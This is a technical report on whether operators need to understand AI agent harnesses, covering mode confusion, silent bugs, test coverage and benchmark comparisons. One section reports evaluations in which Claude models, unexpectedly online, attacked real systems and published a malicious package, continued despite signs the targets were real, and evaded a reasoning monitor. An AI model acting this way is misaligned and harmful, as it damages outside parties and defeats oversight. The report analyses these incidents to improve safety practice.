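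Full control concerns what the user can do and see next, and doesn't guarantee that the user knows which mode the system is in. Bredereke and Lankenau (2002), in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, point out that writers use "mode confusion" in surprisingly different senses. Here it means that the operator believes the system is in one mode while it is in another. In Combéfis and Pecheur's separate test for this, the analyst labels each state with its mode, and the mental model must give the right label after every possible history. A mental model can pass this test and fail the one for full control, or the reverse.

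### A four-state agent and a two-state operator

Both tests can be worked through on one page for a very small agent. Suppose a harness has two permission modes. In Ask mode the main agent asks before it edits a file, and in Auto mode it doesn't. The agent can also start a background subagent, which doesn't ask in either mode. The screen shows a notice when the subagent starts or finishes. The two modes, each with or without the subagent running, give four states. The operator's only command switches the mode, and it always works.

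The operator thinks of the system as having two states: in Ask mode nothing changes without their approval, and in Auto mode something might. They see the notices about the subagent but consider them unimportant.

To compare the two, the team builds a combined machine in which each state pairs the agent's real state with the operator's belief. The team starts from Ask mode with no subagent and the operator correctly believing that the agent is in Ask mode, then follows every possible event. A switch changes both the agent's state and the operator's belief, while a notice changes only the agent's state because the operator ignores it. Only four of the eight conceivable pairs can occur.

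| Real state | Operator's belief | What can appear next | What the operator is prepared for | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, no subagent | Ask | A question; a start notice | A question; either notice | Yes |
| Ask, subagent running | Ask | A question; **an edit without a question**; a finish notice | A question; either notice | **No** |
| Auto, no subagent | Auto | An edit without a question; a start notice | An edit without a question; either notice | Yes |
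| Auto, subagent running | Auto | An edit without a question; a finish notice | An edit without a question; either notice | Yes |

The two differ in the second row, which the operator can reach in two ways. The obvious way is for the agent to start a subagent while in Ask mode. The worse way begins in Auto mode with a subagent already running. The operator gets nervous and switches to Ask mode to stop the edits. The main agent stops editing files, but the subagent continues.

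Telling operators that "edits can sometimes appear without a question, even in Ask mode" prepares them for everything in the second row, so their model passes the full-control test. But this training is nearly useless, because they still can't tell when the files are safe. An operator who believed only that "anything can appear at any time, and I can always switch modes" would also pass, because the switch works in every state and the test doesn't penalise people for expecting too much.

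So the team also needs the test for modes, with labels that match the safety claim. Each label should show whether a file can change without the operator being asked. The label is "no" in Ask mode without a subagent and "yes" in the other three states. To always know the right label, the operator has to track all four states. Even in Auto mode, they have to remember whether a subagent is running, because that determines whether switching to Ask will protect the files. The missing fact, that Ask mode protects files only when no subagent is running, takes one sentence to teach, but it doubles the number of states the operator has to track all day.

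The team could instead change the design so that, in Ask mode, the harness refuses any edit by a background subagent. Claude Code similarly refuses background actions that would have needed approval, as described in the inventory. With this change, the label would depend only on the permission mode, so the operator's original two-state model would be correct without any training. However, some subagents would fail to finish their work.

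If the harness showed no start notice, training couldn't solve the problem. The agent could be in a protected or an unprotected state after the same history, in which the operator has seen nothing, so no mental model would let the operator label both correctly. Combéfis and Pecheur's theory identifies such cases, although their prototype couldn't handle hidden events. Operators couldn't meet a requirement to "understand subagents" in this harness until somebody changed the display or the design.

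### The same method on an autopilot

This way of searching for surprises comes from work on aircraft. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, applied it to an incident from a NASA simulator study with twenty-two airline crews. A captain set an MD-88's autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet, which armed a function that would level the aircraft off there. Close to that altitude, the autopilot began to level off, which disarmed the function. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the climb rate, which took the autopilot out of its levelling-off mode and left nothing to limit the climb. The captain noticed on passing 5,000 feet ("Oops, it didn't arm"), and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500. The only sign that the autopilot had become vulnerable to this was a display that changed from "ALT" to blank.

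Rushby wrote a small state machine for the autopilot and another for a plausible pilot, who believes that the function stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. A program then ran the two together through every possible sequence of events. It found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer.

Leveson and a colleague had already proposed a repair that changed when the function disarms. Rushby made that change and ran the search again, which found that selecting "altitude hold" now disarmed the function while the pilot still believed it was armed. Rushby reversed that part of the repair. The next search found that a second press of the arming button, late in the climb, made the pilot believe the function was cancelled while the aircraft continued to level off. The two machines matched only after a further change. A team that repairs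 a harness should therefore repeat the whole comparison, including the rows that were fine before.

Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by letting the pilot's belief flip to the wrong value at any time. This produced many errors. Rushby then added a light that showed whether the function was armed and had the pilot read it before each action. After that, no pilot action led to a surprise, even for a forgetful pilot. The agent's operator could use a similar light that comes on whenever files can change without the operator being asked. It would help an operator who looks before acting, but not one who sees that the light is off, goes to lunch and misses the subagent starting. The design change would protect the files in that case too.

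Rushby did not know whether the description matched the real autopilot and offered it only as a demonstration. Later work moved closer to real cockpits. *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur) reports applying full control to a realistic autopilot model, and *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combined the search with simulation.

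### What a state machine leaves out

The operator's table lists what the harness permits, and "an edit" stands for any edit that the model could request at any time. The table therefore doesn't depend on predicting the model, so it matters less that a language model can output practically anything while an autopilot has a fixed set of modes. Rushby's description of the autopilot was loose in the same way and even allowed physically impossible sequences of events. If a description that allows too much contains no surprises of the kind in question, a more accurate one won't either. A loose description also produces false alarms, which the team has to examine and rule out.

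The description must still cover everything the harness permits, and it is easy to leave something out. The table assumes that every change to a file counts as an edit. If the harness also lets some shell commands run without asking, and one of them can write to a file, then Ask mode without a subagent is not a protected state, but the table would look the same. The operator in the password example made this mistake about the hook.

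A harness in which a second model reviews actions needs the same treatment. The description has to allow for the reviewer either approving or blocking any command. For a claim that must hold every time, a mode that relies on such a reviewer gets the same label as Auto mode. A safety case can include evidence that the reviewer is very good, but that evidence has to come from testing the reviewer, not from the state machine.

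Some claims, such as "Don't change the public interface", concern what is in an edit rather than whether it needs approval. A team could usefully add a state for "compaction may have removed this instruction", and an operator who sees a notice of compaction could keep track of it. But the model may not follow the instruction even while it is in the prompt, and the table shows harmless and forbidden edits alike as "an edit". The operator still has to read the change, or the team has to write a test that compares the interface before and after it.

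The comparison also can't find an error that the description and the operator share, which is quite likely if both rely on the vendor's documentation. For example, OpenCode doesn't enforce its rule about reading a file before editing it. If a team copied that rule into its state machine and taught it to the operators, the two would agree perfectly and both be wrong. The team needs to check the description against a live session before the comparison. The comparison also can't find bugs that make the harness depart from its specification.

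An operator with a correct mental model may not have it in mind when it is needed. Rushby acknowledges that the method represents only a small part of human thinking and can't detect problems with recall or overloaded attention. Dykstra adds that people fit new information into what they already believe, so an experienced analyst may discount evidence against a favoured hypothesis. The team has to test real operators to find out whether they hold the model that the safety case assigns to them.

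Rushby suggests measuring the load on the operator by the size of the smallest adequate mental model. If that model is very large, the system may be too complex for anyone to operate reliably. Ten independent on/off settings give 1,024 combinations. Rushby describes searching tens of millions of states as routine for a computer, but nobody can keep track of a thousand. The size of the mental model is a more useful measure for an assessor than the number of lines of code in the harness. A million-line harness might require its operator to track only two states, while a much shorter one might require its operator to remember a dozen facts at once.

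When the model is too large for one person, a team can simplify the design or divide the work. *Tasks Decomposition of System Models for Human-Machine Interaction Analysis* (Maudoux, Combéfis and Pecheur, 2015) showed how to split a full-control model into smaller tasks, each of which lets a person control part of the system. The tasks can also be taught in sequence, so that one person gradually learns to control more of the system.

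The leak at the parcel company runs from a ticket to the database and back to a reply. If the company made the obvious division, giving the database tool to one developer and the ticket tool to another, both could understand their own tool fully and neither would be responsible for the path between them. Dykstra treats combining the partial views as a separate responsibility that somebody must hold. Here it would fall to whoever decides that one agent may use both tools in the same session.

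## How far complexity hides failures

The case for requiring operators to understand the whole harness depends on the assumptions that a complex harness can fail without anyone noticing and that operators who understood it would notice. There is good evidence that harnesses fail unnoticed, but much less that understanding them better would have helped the operators.

A silent failure is a wrong result or state with no crash, warning or error to reveal it. An agent that loses an instruction during compaction and carries on working has failed silently.

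### Silent failures in bug reports

Some bugs appear only when the model does something particular and the harness handles it badly, so nobody could find them by examining either one alone. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, searched for such bugs in four open-source projects: the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI, and the agent-building toolkits LangChain and CrewAI. They started with all 32,373 issues filed up to April 2026 and filtered out feature requests, bugs that didn't involve a call to a model, and reports with little discussion. Two of the researchers then spent about 150 hours each on the remaining 3,037 issues and identified 255 such bugs.

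Of the 255 bugs, 108 were silent. Another 71 crashed the session, 34 produced an error message in place of a reply, 33 trapped the agent in a loop of retries, and 9 made it hang.

In one of the silent cases, Codex had edited several files in a Java project when the conversation grew too long and the harness compacted it into a summary that left out the edits. The agent then wrote a new plan and waited for the user, as if it had just started. This looked like an ordinary pause, and the user could discover the problem only by comparing the conversation with the files.

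In another case, a Codex agent coordinating a task started a subagent and gave it a copy of the whole conversation. The harness added a note telling the subagent to treat the next message as its own task, but the subagent's model followed the copied conversation instead and tried to start more subagents. Chen and colleagues don't count this failure as silent, since it showed up as repeated delegation. But someone reading the harness's code would have seen a sensible note in the right place and probably expected it to work.

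Whether a failure is silent depends partly on how the harness handles errors. When a model gave a tool an unusable argument, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases. Gemini CLI often returned the error to the model so it could retry, and 13 of its 29 cases ended in a retry loop. Overall, 56 of Codex's 82 bugs were silent, compared with 5 of LangChain's 47. A harness that recovers from more errors may also hide more of them. But LangChain also crashes because its users combine it with many different models, which often produce output in a format it can't read.

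These numbers don't show how common silent failures are. The true share could be well above 108 in 255, because nobody reports a failure that nobody noticed. It could also be lower, because the filters favoured reports that people had discussed, and puzzling failures may attract more discussion than obvious ones. The researchers sorted only 255 of the reports they read, or 8.4%, by symptom. The study shows that silent failures make up a large part of the reported trouble between models and harnesses, but it can't show that a more complex harness has more of them, because it didn't include a minimal harness for comparison.

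### How much the tests miss

A vendor's tests could catch a silent failure before any operator encounters it. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied ten open-source agents, ranging from about 12,700 to 851,000 lines of code, and measured how well the agents' own tests would do this. They focused on code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads a tool request and decides what to run. This code made up 22% of the lines on average, and the tests ran only 44% of it.

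A test can also run a faulty line of code and still pass. To check for this, a program plants a small error in the code, such as changing "less than" to "greater than", and reruns the tests. The tests catch the error if one that used to pass now fails. The mutation score, which is the share of planted errors that the tests catch, averaged 33.6%, so the tests missed about two-thirds of them. Some of the missed errors were in code that no test ran, while others were in code that a test ran without failing.

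The gaps varied by type of decision. Xiong and colleagues examined 700 of the points where this code makes a decision. The tests tried every outcome for half of the decisions that apply an explicit policy, but for only 14% of those that coordinate the agent's work and 18% of those that handle recovery from errors. This is probably because coordination and recovery decisions depend on what has already happened in a session, which is hard to recreate in a test. It is also hard for an operator to keep in mind.

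The researchers then built a tool that writes tests for this kind of code and applied it to 100 functions from each codebase. It found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 of the new ones by the time the paper was submitted.

One of the bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. When Browser Use saves the history of a session, it replaces passwords and other secrets with placeholders, but it missed any secret in a list inside another list. An operator who understood the purpose of this feature could still have leaked a password. The faulty function is only a few lines long, so a careful reader might have spotted the mistake, but they would first have had to find those lines among about 70,900.

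A later change can bring back a bug that developers have already fixed, and without a test the bug may go unnoticed. In *AGENTBUG-SMITH*, Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues (2026) collected reports of repaired harness bugs and found that only 47% of the repairs came with a test.

#### Whether larger harnesses are worse

One might expect larger harnesses to have weaker tests, because there is more to test. Among Xiong and colleagues' ten agents, the larger ones generally had better tests. This can be checked by ranking the agents by size and again by the share of model-dependent lines that their tests run. If d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents, the rank correlation is

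1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 72) / 990 ≈ 0.56.

A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Using the mutation score instead of coverage gives 0.62. Each of the four largest agents had higher coverage than all six smaller ones.

Ten agents are too few to settle the matter, since a correlation at least this far from zero would turn up nearly one time in ten even if size and coverage were unrelated. But the data don't support the idea that size makes testing worse. Larger projects may simply have more people to write tests, and how those people work seems to matter a lot. Kimi Code, a coding agent with about 166,000 lines, has tests that run 93% of its model-dependent lines. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to reusable parts that imitate the model and the agent's surroundings. GPT Researcher is less than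 a fifth of the size, and its tests run only 11% of its model-dependent lines.

Bug counts don't consistently rise with codebase size either. The tool found 7 bugs in SWE-agent (the smallest agent), 15 in OpenClaw (the largest), 23 in Browser Use and 5 in Kimi Code. It examined the same number of functions in each codebase, so a larger codebase didn't automatically give it more chances to find a bug. The comparison is rough because some codebases may have been easier to test than others.

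Size still matters to an operator who has to understand the whole harness. OpenClaw's tests cover a larger share of its model-dependent code than SWE-agent's do, but OpenClaw is 67 times as large, so it contains far more untested code. If bugs are about equally common per function, it also contains far more bugs. An assessor who cares about one barrier can check how well the tests cover that barrier, but the operator has to understand all of the untested code.

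### A harness that its builder understood

Nobody is likely to understand a harness better than the person who built it. Joshi applied the 30-item checklist mentioned earlier to Crewroom, Joshi's own desktop harness, which already had 1,126 files of tests. Eleven items held, 14 did not, and Joshi left the other 5 untested.

In some of the worst failures, the harness showed the user misleading messages. Joshi started a 30-second command and pressed stop after four seconds. The harness immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion", but the command ran to the end and made all its changes. This happened in all three attempts. In another test, the harness reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, although it was still running and later finished.

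An operator who saw these messages would think they had prevented something. A safety case that relied on the operator to stop the agent would fail here even if the operator noticed the danger immediately and pressed the right key.

The score of 14 failures is weak evidence about other harnesses. Joshi wrote the harness, the checklist and the scoring rule, and nobody else scored the results. One counterexample was enough to fail an item, most scenarios ran only once, and the 14 failures come from 12 distinct observations. All the scored runs used a mode with no person present to answer questions.

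However, the exercise does show that deep understanding can help. Joshi had a good idea of where to look, having seen many of these problems while building Crewroom and testing other harnesses. But it took a test to show that the stop command didn't stop anything.

### Why features that work alone can fail together

Another of Joshi's failures came from two limits that each worked correctly. When the model's provider is overloaded, Crewroom gives up after five rounds of waiting or after ten minutes, whichever comes first. The screen showed only the ten-minute limit. In the tests, the five rounds ended after a little over four minutes, so Crewroom gave up more than five minutes before the limit shown on the screen.

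Engineers call it a feature interaction when features that work separately produce an unwanted result together. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of features. With n features, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 20 features make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A 21st feature adds 20 pairs and 190 triples.

The telephone industry ran into this problem in the 1980s, when software made it easy to add services to a phone line. Call waiting alerts a customer to a second call during a conversation, while another service forwards calls when the line is busy. A customer with both gives the exchange conflicting instructions. Some interactions were harder to foresee. A customer could block calls from their phone to a particular number, then call a friend whose phone forwarded calls to that number, and the call would go through. The hook that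 protected .env had the same kind of gap. Researchers at Bellcore, the American telephone companies' laboratory, named the problem, and a series of workshops on it had begun by 1992.

Most pairs of features never interact, so 190 is only the number of places where something could go wrong. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined how many conditions had to coincide to trigger real failures. In a NASA database system, a single condition was enough for 67% of the failures, two or fewer for 93%, and three or fewer for 98%. Failures in a web browser and a web server tended to involve more conditions, but never more than six.

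One test can try many pairs of settings at once. If a harness has 20 on/off settings, eight well-chosen configurations are enough to try every pair in all four combinations. A person trying to understand the interactions would still have to think about the pairs one by one. The rapid growth in combinations is therefore a better argument for systematic testing than for asking operators to understand everything.

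Kuhn and colleagues say that testing small combinations works well provided that each setting has only a few values and the software's behaviour doesn't depend on a complicated sequence of events. Agents often meet neither condition, since a model can output almost any text and the harness's next step may depend on hours of earlier conversation. Testing eight configurations would probably not reveal a bug that appears only after someone has left a session alone for an hour.

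### Three changes that looked like one decline

For about a month in the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three separate changes, all in the software around the model.

| Change | In effect | Models affected | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The agent seemed less intelligent |
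| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | The agent was forgetful and repeated itself |
| A limit on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | The agent wrote worse code |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately. At the old setting, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the new setting was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. The program displayed a notice of the change, and users could reverse it with a command, but most kept the new default. Anthropic eventually restored the old one after more complaints.

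A bug made Claude Code remove old reasoning more often than the engineers intended. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that later replies can take account of why the agent did something. Anthropic's servers also keep a temporary copy of each recent prompt, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. The cache expires after an hour without activity, so resuming the session is expensive. To save users money, the engineers meant to drop the old reasoning once, when a session resumed after an idle hour. Instead, the harness dropped it again on every turn after that, and the agent went on working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The repeated deletions also prevented later requests from using the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

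The limit on replies was an instruction added to the system prompt, telling the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final replies. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance.

The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic's staff and tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

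The caching bug had passed several human and automated reviews, tests of individual functions and of the whole program, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It also arose from the interaction between the harness's handling of the conversation, Anthropic's servers and the model's reasoning. Two unrelated changes then made it harder to find: an internal experiment with message queues, and a change to how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions. Anthropic's staff missed it even when they tested the version customers used. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

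Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. When the reviewer had all the relevant code, including code from other parts of the system, it found the bug using Opus 4.7 but not using Opus 4.6. This is good evidence for Schneier's view that someone has to analyse a system as a whole. But the analysis needed code that Anthropic had and its customers did not, so the evidence supports asking the vendor, more than the operator, to understand the whole system.

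### Security tests with an open internet connection

A harness can also work as designed while the people running it are wrong about its surroundings. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described tests in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets on a closed network, and were told in the prompt that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

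Neither company knew this until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past test runs, after hearing about a similar incident at OpenAI. By then, one model had published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems had installed it. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that the search had missed.

Reading the prompt would have misled an operator, because it contained the false statement. Anthropic lists several checks that could have revealed the problem sooner, including testing every possible route to the internet before the evaluations began and watching the logs while they ran. None of these requires much knowledge of how the harness works.

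It is less clear what the models believed about their surroundings. In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, which had relied too heavily on the models' own stated reasoning. Researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the package, from various points in its run and given it clearer signs that the systems were real. The model usually continued the attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

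Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run and found that it would have missed this incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. An operator who followed the same reasoning could also have been misled. Monitors that check actions as they happen and can block them caught the behaviour reliably.

OpenAI's incident that July also involved a false belief that agents were isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them separate.

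### What would have caught each failure

For a safety case, the important question is what would have caught these failures in time. The table gives a judgement for each of the main cases, assuming an operator who understands the harness as well as an outsider could but can't see the vendor's private code.

| Failure | Would the operator have caught it? | What else could have caught or prevented it? |
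|---|---|---|
| Compaction left out earlier edits | Probably, if they checked the files after each compaction | An automatic comparison of the summary with the log of edits |
| A subagent tried to start more subagents | They might have seen it happening, but probably wouldn't have predicted it | A rule in the harness that stops subagents from starting others |
| A secret remained in the saved history | Only by studying the right few lines | A test with a secret in a nested list |
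| The stop command didn't stop the work | Not from the screen | A test that checks whether the command is still running |
| The agent reasoned less by default | Yes, because the program announced it | A comparison of results before and after the change |
| The harness kept deleting old reasoning | Probably not | A test that resumes an idle session and continues for several turns |
| A limit on replies made the code worse | They might have found the sentence, but not its effect | A wider set of performance tests |
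| A closed test network had internet access | Not by studying the harness | An attempt to reach the internet from inside; a network that blocks it |

The change in default reasoning is the only clear case of complexity hiding a failure, and most users who learned of that change did nothing about it. In the compaction case, the operator would need to know one fact about summaries and act on it, which is far less than understanding the whole harness. In most of the other cases, tests, logs or barriers would have worked better than operators understanding the system.

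However, the right test is easy to think of once the failure is known. To catch the caching bug beforehand, somebody would have had to realise that idle sessions were worth testing, which takes a fairly detailed understanding of how the harness treats them. Barriers require understanding too. The security tests had a barrier on paper, and it failed because nobody checked it. So tests and isolation still depend on understanding, but much of it is needed by the people who design them, who may work for the vendor.

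The cases are also a biased sample. People discovered these failures through complaints, tests and logs, so tests and logs naturally look useful. If an operator's knowledge of a harness prevents an accident, usually no bug report or postmortem records it. None of these studies compares operators who understood their harness with operators who didn't, and only such a comparison could show how many failures that understanding prevents.

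## What layered features add to capability

Operators who had to understand their whole harness would need a much smaller one, because nobody can learn a million lines of code before starting work. The usual objection is that the agent would then do its job worse, since the vendor added those features for a reason. If so, requiring operators to understand the harness would make the agent less capable, and some organisations might reasonably prefer to accept more risk.

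Researchers have tested how much layered features add to capability by giving the same model the same tasks in different harnesses. Some found almost no difference, while others found that one harness nearly doubled the score.

### Ordinary coding tasks

In February 2026, METR compared two vendors' harnesses with its own by measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes about half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a bare agent loop, and ran GPT-5 in Codex and in its own Triframe.

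A time horizon depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the test. To account for this, METR used a bootstrap, drawing many random samples from the original results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the time horizons for each one. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about the same as a coin toss. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

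Codex was the simpler harness in the second comparison, so only the first result looks good for simple harnesses. Codex runs a single loop, while Triframe uses subagents before every action to give advice, propose actions and rate the proposals. METR also used two models that are now old and tested the agents with nobody present, whereas people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively.

The best-controlled comparison is *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), which ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, the hundred-line harness. Its main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source projects. Liu and Han also repeated runs with nothing changed, because a model can solve a bug once and fail on the next attempt. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness typically changed 13% of outcomes, the same share as rerunning the same harness.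 Switching model changed 26%.

A tiny harness such as mini-SWE-agent can fix bugs about as well as a commercial product such as Claude Code. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model tested, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points on average over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. These results are much stronger evidence than the published scores that Barbaste and colleagues compared, which were self-reported and came from different models and dates.

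Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 tasks when Claude Code had no file-editing tools, when it had no shell, and when it was swapped for a release from a year earlier. The model presumably did the same things another way with the tools it still had.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used mostly private tasks, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in a neutral one, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's. The Opus figure averages out two opposite results. In Anthropic's harness, Opus scored 9 points lower on repairing company code and about 24 points higher on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this split only after seeing the data, and there were only 19 contest problems, so it may not replicate.

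Harnesses can differ much more in token use than in success rate. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's success rates in the three harnesses were within 8 points of each other, but one harness used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. A smaller harness doesn't necessarily use fewer tokens. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Code sent about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sent 800. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens overall.

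### Where the harness made a large difference

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. In December 2025, the team that runs it reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's own harness, CORE-Agent, and 78% in Claude Code. Correcting grading mistakes raised the Claude Code score to 95%.

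The older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code. The team wasn't sure why the newer model did better in Claude Code. Anthropic may have tuned it to work well there, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered it. If the second explanation is right, the result gives little support for adding more features.

The clearest case for layered features comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%.

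ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two harnesses differ for an earlier model. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects, while the adapted harness preserves its reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the cost of the run fell from about $26,000 to $19,000. OpenAI had reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

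A harness needs only these two features to get the gain, so it could still be quite short. But they are two of the hardest features to inspect. ARC Prize describes the preserved reasoning as opaque, and Codex's compaction produces an encrypted item. An operator can learn in a few minutes what both features do, but can't read what they carry from one step to the next. Requiring operators to understand how these features behave would therefore sacrifice almost no performance here, but GPT-6.2 Astra's score could fall by 30 points if operators had to be able to read everything in the harness.

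Context management also helps when the context window is very small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness. The first gave the model the full conversation, while the second shortened older tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the first solved 43 of 169 tasks and the second solved 72.

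With larger context windows, features like compaction may hardly matter. mini-SWE-agent has no compaction, and in one of Liu and Han's runs it ran out of context on 11 of the 45 hardest tasks. The other two harnesses compact the conversation, but they failed most of those tasks too.

The evidence on teams of subagents is harder to interpret. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on questions that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Each model ran in a simple loop, in a harness that wrote a plan before carrying it out, and in a team with a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the best harness for Claude Opus 4.7 beat the worst by 28 points, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software defect count as failures. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points.

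The simple loop did worst with Opus on those questions, but it had a different web tool from the other two. The plan-first harness, which had the same search tool as the team, also beat the simple loop, so the search tool may explain some of the apparent gain from teamwork.

### Harnesses that an AI improved

If an AI can automatically add features to a harness and measure the results, researchers should be able to find out which features help. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a harness whose only tool was a shell. Over ten rounds, GPT-5.4 read records of the agent's attempts, edited the harness and tested it again on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. The success rate rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

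Lin and colleagues then added each new part to the original harness separately. "Middleware" in the table is code that runs between the agent's steps, such as a check before the agent finishes.

| Harness | All 89 tasks | 55 medium tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 78.2% | 51.7% |
| With the new memory only | 75.3% | 83.6% | 63.3% |
| With the new tools only | 73.0% | 87.3% | 46.7% |
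| With the new middleware only | 71.9% | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| With the new system prompt only | 67.4% | 78.2% | 46.7% |
| With all of them | 77.0% | 88.2% | 53.3% |

The memory, which consisted of twelve lessons from earlier attempts, helped most. The new shell tool was 1,364 lines long and helped less. An operator who had to choose one would probably be better off with the lessons, which are also much easier to read.

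The gains from separate components also don't simply add together. Memory, tools and middleware gained 11.1 points in total when tested separately, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. On the hard tasks, memory alone beat the complete harness by 10 points. Lin and colleagues found that the memory, middleware and system prompt all pushed the agent to recheck its work, so together they used up its limited time on repeated checks. GPT-5.4 also predicted only 11% of the tasks that its edits would break.

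Each of the 89 tasks is worth about one percentage point, so the ranking of the parts is only suggestive. On SWE-bench Verified, the complete harness raised the score only from 75.2% to 75.6%.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, ran the same method on some of the tasks in a newer version of Terminal-Bench and tested the resulting harness on 34 others. Averaged over three models, the success rate on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after. The method had apparently fitted the harness to particular tasks rather than making it better in general.

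They also tried the much simpler method of running the original harness five times and choosing the best attempt. When the task's own tests did the choosing, this succeeded on 82.0% of the tasks, compared with 69.7% for the evolved harness. When the model chose, it succeeded on 72.3%, compared with 67.4%. Repeated attempts can therefore increase capability without adding anything for an operator to understand. But they only work if the failed attempts can be thrown away, so the parcel company could use them to fix a bug but not to send replies to a customer.

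The result was very different on ARC-AGI-3, where Opus 4.8 scored 43.3% when it retried the games in a fixed harness and 77.5% when it could rewrite the harness for each game. It scored 59.3% when it could change only the memory. The agents wrote their own tools, such as one for comparing frames. Wang and colleagues suggest that most solvable Terminal-Bench tasks need only a shell and a basic prompt, while an unfamiliar game gives the model more reason to add to the harness. This is a problem for safety cases because nobody can study a harness in advance if the agent writes it during the task.

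### Why a feature helps one agent and not another

The type of task explains much of the disagreement. Hugo Bowne-Anderson, in an essay on harness design, suggests judging a job by how many actions the agent must coordinate and how much information it must retain. Fixing one bug usually requires little coordination or memory, but discovering the rules of a game over hundreds of moves requires a lot of memory, so it makes sense that preserved reasoning helps there.

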